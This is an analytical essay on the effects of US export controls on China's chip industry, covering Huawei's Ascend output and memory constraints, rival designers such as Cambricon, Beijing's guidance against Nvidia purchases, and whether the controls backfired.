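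Huawei seems to have designed its next AI chip around this problem. The two dies in the Ascend 950 measure only about 400 square millimetres each, which would raise the yield in this example to about 38%. Nikkei Asia and Epoch AI both report that Huawei makes its latest Ascend chips with N+3. TechInsights was therefore too pessimistic in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), where it judged that low yields on large dies would make N+3 unviable for data-centre AI chips.

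### Memory, mature chips and Chinese tools

Caixin's October 2022 cover story reported that ChangXin's production line in Hefei had opened in September 2019 with a design capacity of 120,000 wafers a month. The company had planned two more lines, and the second phase was still under construction. Yangtze Memory wanted to greatly expand production of its 128-layer chips and begin trial production of a 232-layer product, but several people in the industry said this would now be difficult. According to a person close to local policymakers, ChangXin, Yangtze Memory and SMIC could not run their lines without some machines that only American firms supplied.

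Chinese chipmakers could keep growing by making older chips. SMIC had already added capacity at 28 nm after American restrictions in 2020 cut it off from US tools for 10 nm and below. People in the industry expected the two memory makers to turn to mature processes as well. The state-owned investor saw room to expand because China had less than 20% of the world market for mature chips. But Chinese factories still relied on foreign tools to make them. A source at a foundry told Caixin that American and Japanese companies still dominated most equipment for 28 nm and below.

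By December 2024 the share of Chinese tools had risen. In the article by Du and colleagues, a former executive at a wafer plant in southern China said that domestic equipment made up "as much as 40%" of some new lines, which had been "unimaginable before". Huatai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, said that the local share had reached 20% to 30% for some kinds of equipment. Both figures describe the strongest cases, so the industry average was probably lower. It is also unclear whether the 40% refers to the number of machines or to spending. A factory could buy many cheap Chinese tools while spending most of its budget on foreign lithography.

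Some of this replacement began before the 2022 controls. CSIS cites a May 2021 report on Yangtze Memory as an example of Chinese chipmakers trying to remove American companies from their supply chains. More recently, Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein Research, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese toolmakers had made meaningful progress except in lithography.

Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, gave a much higher figure for chips themselves. According to the machine-written summary of his commentary, Caixin's *China’s Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025), half of the chips used in China are now made there, up from 13.5% in 2013. It is unclear from the summary whether this counts chips by number or value, or whether it includes foreign-owned factories in China. Cheap chips made with older technology could account for much of the rise, so the figure is weak evidence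 about AI chips.

### Ascend and its software problem

Chinese buyers turned to Huawei's Ascend chips partly because the chips Nvidia could still sell them were too weak. Caixin's *White House’s Squeeze on Nvidia Chip Exports Is Turning Into a Win* (2024) reported that Nvidia's H20 was "so underwhelming" that local firms were switching. The article's machine-written summary says Huawei expected to ship about 400,000 Ascend chips in 2024, far more than the year before, but gives no source for the number.

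The same summary gives more detail on why companies found it hard to switch. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, and a company that moves to Ascend has to adapt its code to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. The AI company iFlytek trained its Spark model entirely on Ascend 910B chips, but its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said the company needed extra time to move its development tools and recheck its algorithms. An executive at a Chinese internet giant said colleagues were reluctant to leave CUDA because of the cost of rewriting algorithms and the shortage of tools to help.

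*Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (Zhang and Jia, 2025) reported that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, admitted that CANN was hard to learn. Xu argued that engineers would switch to it if they could no longer get Nvidia chips, and promised to make it fully open-source by the end of 2025. This may well work in time, but Huawei still had far to go when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. DeepSeek could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

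The machine-written summary of Caixin's *How Chinese Chipmakers Could React to Tighter U.S. Export Controls* (2025) says Chinese firms achieved "over 95% localization in new data centers by late 2024". Elsewhere it attributes the figure to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company whose new centres in Hohhot and Harbin ran almost entirely on domestic AI chips. It is more believable that the figure applies to China Mobile alone, because Nvidia still had about 66% of China's market for AI computing chips in 2024, against 23% for Huawei, according to Bernstein figures quoted by Nikkei Asia.

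### 384 weaker chips against 72 stronger ones

Huawei could not match the performance of Nvidia's individual chips, so it linked more chips together. In 2025 it introduced a "supernode", a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips joined by fast connections to work as one machine. Liu, in *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions*, wrote that it had "almost double" the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips. Each Ascend chip has about a third of the performance of one of Nvidia's, so 384 of them equal about 128 Nvidia chips, or about 1.8 times the 72 in Nvidia's system.

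The comparison is correct on paper, but Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to reach that performance. Liu and Han cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the system delivers nearly twice the performance, with energy consumption 2.5 times as high. They don't say whether the 2.5 figure applies to the whole system or to each unit of computing. If it applies to the whole system, each calculation takes about 1.4 times as much energy as on Nvidia's machine. If it applies to each unit of computing, the whole system draws about 4.4 times as much power.

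Zhang and Jia called Huawei's system the largest single AI cluster in the world when it was launched. This can only be true if "cluster" means tightly linked machines, because training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips. Huawei plans a system of 8,192 chips for late 2026 and one of more than 15,000 for late 2027. Bigger systems are harder to use well. Epoch AI explains that every chip in the 384-chip version can exchange data with every other at full speed, but that Huawei can't manage this with thousands of chips, so performance will depend more on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

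Several people in the industry told Liu that few customers wanted even the 384-chip system. A source at a Chinese AI chip maker said that such systems often cost tens of millions of yuan and were mainly for big state-owned companies running finished models. Linking hundreds of chips also made cooling, power supply and stability much harder. Several experts thought that about 64 chips were enough for nearly all such work, and that the benefits of adding more shrank rapidly. A representative of a computing company wanted systems of existing sizes that ran reliably for a long time.

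Overall demand was also in doubt. A source at a cloud vendor told Liu and Han in October 2025 that China's AI computing centres were using less than 30% of their capacity.

Those broader doubts did not last. In the first quarter of 2026, demand for domestic AI computing power rose 417% from a year earlier while supply rose 128%, so demand more than doubled relative to supply. The figures come from a state-backed research academy and appear in Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026). Between April and July, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai paused or limited new subscriptions for individual users. The summary of an April article by Caixin (2026) attributes part of the surge to AI agents, which can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. The boom does not resolve the narrower objection, because customers who need more computing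 power may still prefer many 64-chip systems to a few huge ones.

### How many Ascend chips, and who made the parts?

Caixin's account of where Huawei made its chips was misleading. Zhang and Jia wrote that sanctions had forced Ascend production back to the Chinese mainland, resulting in the 910B and 910C. But a teardown cited by Epoch AI found that a 910C contained main dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung or SK Hynix. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published two weeks before Zhang and Jia's article appeared in English, listed stockpiled dies, continued TSMC production and the HBM bottleneck in its headline.

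Outside estimates of Ascend output vary considerably. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The plan for the whole Ascend line was up to 1.6 million dies, or 800,000 chips if each uses two. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. Part of the gap comes from counting different models, but Epoch AI's 2026 figure is still nearly twice what the earlier plan implied. It matches a later *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's own expectations.

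Memory explains much of how Huawei could reach 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that half of them use a slower, more available type of memory instead of HBM. Of the rest, it estimates that 430,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, 80,000 on newly smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 on Chinese HBM, mostly from ChangXin. Liu and Han blamed manufacturing, especially SMIC's crowded lines and low yields, for holding back Chinese AI chips. Manufacturing did limit production, but by 2026 HBM was probably the tighter limit for Huawei.

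Even 1.5 million chips would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, and they are much more powerful than Huawei's. Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, and Nvidia's would equal about 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. The Ascend 950 has about half the computing performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

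Huawei's position is stronger inside China because Nvidia can send only part of its output there. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia was "100% out of China" and that its share had fallen from 95% to zero, but later estimates seem inconsistent with this. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, still put Nvidia's share at 55% in 2026 and called it the market leader.

### Cambricon and the other chip designers

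The shortage also helped Huawei's Chinese rivals, above all Cambricon. Cambricon's revenue rose more than 43-fold to 2.88 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, Liu and Han reported, after a major order from ByteDance. The increase was so large partly because revenue started from only about 65 million yuan. On 28 August, Cambricon's shares briefly became the most expensive on the Chinese mainland. Two weeks later, *Cambricon’s Meteoric Rise Collides With Harsh Reality Check* (Liu and Han, 2025) described the rally as "fueled by investor fervor". But there was also a real business behind the rally. Cambricon made its first annual net profit in 2025 and is now a core supplier to Alibaba's cloud division, according to Nikkei Asia.

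Enflame, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX were still losing money when they applied to list in Shanghai, after regulators eased the rules for unprofitable hardware companies in June 2025. Moore Threads had lost 4.6 billion yuan from 2022 to 2024, and MetaX 2.72 billion. Du Hai, a manager at Baidu's cloud division, expected the dozen or so Chinese AI chip firms to shrink to three or four camps. Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu have an advantage over Huawei because their chips are compatible with CUDA.

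All of these companies need manufacturing capacity. Cambricon reportedly planned to more than triple its output in 2026, but TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that competition for SMIC's N+2 capacity could prevent this. Central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer gets, so a designer can't simply outbid the others. People briefed on the matter told Nikkei Asia that Huawei receives the most support, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit. Caixin reported that by August 2026, a chip designer that secured production capacity was almost certain to find customers.

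## How did Chinese companies and officials describe the controls, and were they right?

People in the Chinese chip industry mainly described the controls to Caixin as a "double-edged sword" that would also hurt American firms, a "fatal blow" to China's supply chain, a limited disruption, or a spur to self-reliance. These descriptions mostly refer to different companies and lengths of time, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The prediction that Chinese chips would replace American ones faster has held up well, but the prediction that China would also catch up quickly has so far failed for AI chips.

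### Who said what

Gu Wenjun of ICwise called the October 2022 rules a double-edged sword because American toolmakers earned so much in China. Caixin took up the idea in two headlines, *Export Curbs Will Weigh on U.S. Firms* (2022) and, a week later, *U.S. Chip Restrictions Cut Deep* (2022). The second article opened with Gu's metaphor without naming him. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, also said that such curbs hurt others and backfire on the country that imposes them, according to ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*. The newsletter noted that official statements stressed harm to the world market rather than to China. A Communist Party congress was in session that week, and highlighting a setback for one of the Party's main goals was in nobody's interest.

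The claim was mostly wrong for toolmakers in the first two years. In December 2024, Du and colleagues reported that American, Japanese and Dutch equipment companies' revenue in China was still growing. Nvidia did lose heavily, but only later, and partly because of Beijing's actions.

The phrase "fatal blow" came from an unnamed senior industry insider, who said the December 2024 blacklist covered virtually all the leading companies in China's chip supply chain. Du and colleagues wrote that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had made a "similar comment". But she said no administration had been tougher, which is a claim about effort rather than damage.

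Companies with shareholders to reassure were calmer. The toolmaker Naura said in a stock exchange filing that its blacklisting would not materially affect its business, according to the machine-written summary of Caixin's *Chinese Chip Firms Play Down Impact of New U.S. Export Curbs* (2024). Empyrean, which makes chip design software, called the impact manageable. Naura's shares fell 3.93% and Empyrean's 1.97% the day after the announcement, so investors did not expect the controls to ruin either company. But a week later Empyrean announced that a state-owned company was taking control of its board to help it deal with industry bottlenecks, which suggests the blacklisting mattered more than Empyrean's first statement implied.

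Industry experts quoted in the October 2022 cover story, which Sixth Tone reprinted, already thought the rules might speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. In 2024 a person familiar with China's chip policies told Du and colleagues that every part of the industry had been "driven into a corner" and had to find its own path. Gu expected the share of Chinese technology to surge and the technological gap to shrink rapidly within two to three years.

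The December 2024 explainer by Du and colleagues includes descriptions of the controls as a fatal blow, as having limited impact and as a spur, without reconciling them. It attributes the claim of limited impact to several newly blacklisted companies but doesn't name Naura. An employee of one toolmaker said the company made most core components itself and could find Chinese substitutes for the rest.

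An analyst in Caixin's article on Naura and Empyrean offered a way to reconcile the three, judging by the article's summary. The analyst expected the blacklisted companies' revenue to hold up in 2025 but thought they would struggle to develop their next generation of products without American components. A company could therefore truthfully tell shareholders that its 2025 sales were safe while its engineers worried about developing later products.

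### What Beijing said and did

The official wording hardly changed in four years. Mao accused the United States of abusing export controls in October 2022, and the commerce ministry made the same accusation in December 2024 and November 2026. Because the wording stayed so constant, readers can learn little from it about how much the controls hurt.

China's actions changed much more. In 2022 the China Semiconductor Industry Association said it was "troubled" and warned of damage to trust in the global industry. In 2024 Beijing retaliated within a day. On 3 December the commerce ministry banned exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military suppliers. It also tightened controls on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony, graphite and superhard materials. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in chips, LEDs and solar cells.

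Du and colleagues wrote that the impact "could be huge", citing a US Geological Survey estimate that a complete ban on gallium and germanium could cut American GDP by $3.4 billion. That is about 0.01% of the US economy, which doesn't support the word "huge", though the figure may understate the trouble for a defence manufacturer that cannot get a particular material. Rare earths gave China far more leverage in 2025.

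Also on 3 December, associations for the semiconductor, internet, car and communications industries urged their members to be cautious about buying American chips. The appeals were not binding, but a salesperson at a major American chipmaker told Caixin that they would influence purchases in the medium to long term. Cutting purchases could hurt both sides. Qualcomm earned nearly half its revenue in China, and it had about 65% of Chinese orders for the chips that run car dashboards and displays. According to the machine-written summary of Caixin's *Backlash From Key Chinese Industries as U.S. Expands Chip Export Restrictions* (2024), Intel and AMD had nearly 90% of the market for the main processors in data centres.

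On 9 December 2024 China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Du and colleagues described the investigation as "widely seen as a retaliatory shot". The timing supports this, since the investigation began a week after the new US controls and about four years after the purchase.

In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its approval, as Caixin's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025) reported. According to the article's machine-written summary, the fine could be about $580 million, or up to $2.9 billion if the regulator judged the violations particularly serious.

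### The guidance against buying Nvidia's chips

In the summer of 2025, Beijing began to discourage Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, just as Washington allowed its sale again. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July over what it called a backdoor risk, meaning built-in technology that could track the chip or shut it down remotely. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) noted that the regulator had cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Those calls were proposals and do not show that any H20 contained such a function. A week later, Caixin's *Nvidia Denies AI Chip Has Backdoors* (2025) reported the company's denial.

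The guidance itself was less public. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent notices to various firms over the previous few weeks. The notices discouraged use of the H20 most strongly for government and national security work. They were not an outright ban, according to the longer version of the story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

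Caixin's news briefing that evening, *Trump Teases China Sales for Advanced Nvidia Chips* (2025), led with the news that Trump was open to sales of a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. The public part of the briefing doesn't mention the notices. In October Liu and Han wrote that H20 sales had never materialised "due to regulatory obstacles on both sides". The phrase is accurate but leaves out what the Chinese obstacle was.

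Caixin may have been cautious here, but the difference could also come from its sources. Regulators announced the summons and the antitrust finding themselves, while only unnamed people described the notices.

The pressure increased in September, when the internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). In November Chinese regulators barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports*. ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips that year than any other Chinese company. Qianer Liu wrote in *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*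 that it had hoarded them for fear that Washington would cut off supply.

By 6 October 2025, when Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, the company had a US licence to sell the H20, and Chinese guidance was a large part of what was preventing sales. Huang blamed American export controls, and Caixin's *U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia's China Market, CEO Says* (2025) put that explanation in its headline. Huang wanted Washington to loosen the controls and had little to gain by criticising Beijing.

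The zero should also be read narrowly, as a claim about new sales of AI chips that autumn. The article's summary puts Nvidia's revenue from mainland China and Hong Kong, across all products, at $2.769 billion in the quarter to 27 July 2025, down 24.5% from a year earlier, so Nvidia had not lost all its business in China.

### The case that the controls would backfire

The fullest version of the backfire argument in Caixin is the December 2024 commentary, probably by the brokerage economist Gao Ruidong. According to its machine-written summary, the commentary contrasts the controls with the 1980s chip dispute with Japan, when American companies pressed for action and worked closely with their government. This time, American companies wanted to keep their Chinese customers. Japan and the Netherlands were also reluctant partners, and had agreed to restrict exports but not to completely stop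 their engineers from servicing machines in China. The commentary argues that the controls would therefore leak, and that Chinese companies would use the time to build up their own technology.

According to the summary of the commentary, China's share of the global chip supply chain grew from 1.3% in 2020 to 3.2% in 2023, while the country accounted for 34.4% of world demand. If the first pair of figures refers to chips sold, Chinese suppliers could have met less than a tenth of Chinese demand, even if they had exported nothing. China's share grew quickly, but this is hardly evidence that the controls had failed. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Wei Shaojun's later claim that China makes half the chips it uses, unless Wei was counting very differently.

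Gao's main statistic is the ratio of American toolmakers' revenue (apparently from China) to recorded American exports of chipmaking machinery. It rose from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024, which implies that the share of this revenue coming from goods shipped from outside the United States rose from about 38% to 68%.

This is reasonable evidence that American companies were supplying more of their Chinese customers from factories abroad. The commentary's summary mentions new plants in Singapore for Applied Materials and KLA, and Lam's largest plant, in Malaysia. But some of the $68 may have come from maintenance and other services, which export figures for machinery would miss. The ratio also doesn't show that anyone broke the rules, since American companies could still legally sell China many tools for mature chips.

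At most, the ratio shows that the controls leaked, not that they backfired. A leak can be a reason to tighten controls as well as to drop them, and the December 2024 rule on foreign-made tools targeted this kind of production. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with two of the four descriptions. American toolmakers whose Chinese revenue kept growing had not suffered much from the double-edged sword, and Chinese factories that kept buying their machines had not yet replaced them.

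Some American researchers reached conclusions similar to Gao's. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) supported keeping AI technology from the Chinese military but called cutting American firms off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". The best Chinese example in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* is ChangXin, which helped raise China's share of the world memory market from almost nothing to 5% in five years.

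### Faster substitution, but a wider gap

Chinese chips have taken a larger share of their home market. Guotai Haitong Securities, a Chinese brokerage, forecast that the foreign share of chips in China's AI servers would fall from 63% to 42% by 2025, Liu and Han reported. China's world share of mature chips has also grown. A state-owned investor put it below 20% in 2022, and a Rhodium Group estimate quoted by DW put it at roughly 30% by April 2026.

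American controls were only part of the reason Chinese companies turned to domestic chips. Beijing also told companies to avoid Nvidia and offered energy subsidies to data centres that used less efficient Chinese chips, according to MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*. The American controls and Beijing's measures probably reinforced each other, because companies had less reason to resist Beijing's instructions once they couldn't get the best American chips anyway.

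The domestic share can also rise without more or better domestic chips. Suppose Chinese companies supply 40 chips and foreign companies 60. If the foreign supply falls to 10 and nothing else changes, the Chinese share doubles to 80%, but buyers have half as many chips. A milder version of this happened in 2025. The research firm Bernstein estimated Chinese demand for AI chips at $39.5 billion and thought renewed H20 sales would leave only $2.5 billion unmet. Without those sales, Liu and Han put the shortfall at more than $10 billion.

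The shortage got much worse in early 2026, when demand for domestic computing power grew more than three times as fast as supply. In the headline of its August cover story, Caixin credits the "U.S. tech blockade" with sparking a boom for Chinese chipmakers. But chipmakers that can sell everything they make during a shortage have not shown that customers would choose their chips over Nvidia's.

The boom also hurt China's AI developers. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) said the shortage threatened to "throttle" the industry's expansion, and its summary lists outages and price rises at MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. The controls were one cause, along with the sudden popularity of AI agents and Beijing's own limits on imports.

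Chinese companies have kept asking for Nvidia chips when given the choice. Reuters' *Chinese tech giants pursue Nvidia AI chips despite Beijing's warning* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance still wanted their H20 orders processed after Beijing's guidance. In August 2026, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). Washington had cleared some Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 each, so by then Beijing was restricting purchases more than Washington was.

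China's planning agency approves each order, and companies have to keep most of the chips in Hong Kong, which is short of power and space. Nvidia holds an estimated 500,000 H200s made mainly for China. At 700 watts each, they would draw 350 megawatts before cooling, and Hong Kong has about 581 megawatts of data-centre capacity.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the strongest argument for keeping the controls. McGuire argues that the American lead in AI comes from computing power, because China matches or beats the United States in data, talent, electricity and everything else that matters. The lead therefore depends on the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips.

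The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and company roadmaps imply they will be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, well above public estimates at the time. Even at those volumes, Huawei would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

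Later evidence mostly supports the calculation. Epoch AI puts Huawei's computing power in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, close to McGuire's estimate. Gu predicted that the gap would shrink rapidly, but two years later the gap in AI chips has widened, even though Chinese chips have gained market share in China.

McGuire is less convincing about Beijing's motives. He called its refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win access to better chips. But Beijing kept restricting imports for months after Washington had offered the much better H200, which looks more like protection for Chinese chipmakers, though Beijing may have had both motives.

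A more serious objection is that computing power matters only for what companies do with it. TechRepublic reported that recent models from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek had narrowed the gap with leading American models despite the chip shortage. Defenders of the controls can reply that these companies would have narrowed it further with more chips, and DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. CSIS made a related point about Huawei's 2023 phone, saying that Chinese progress can show that controls fall short of their aims without showing that they are useless.

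### Renting chips abroad

McGuire noted that Chinese companies could legally rent American chips through the cloud, which left one large gap in the controls. The rule of 16 November 2026 was meant to narrow it. Besides the limits on computing power, the rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

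The commerce ministry responded the next day, saying the United States had interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries and had departed from the consensus between the two presidents (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It also threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The threat came days before Trump and Xi were due to meet (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so it was probably also a bargaining position. If the rule stays in force, Chinese AI developers will have to replace some of the computing power they rent abroad, and domestic chipmakers already can't meet demand.
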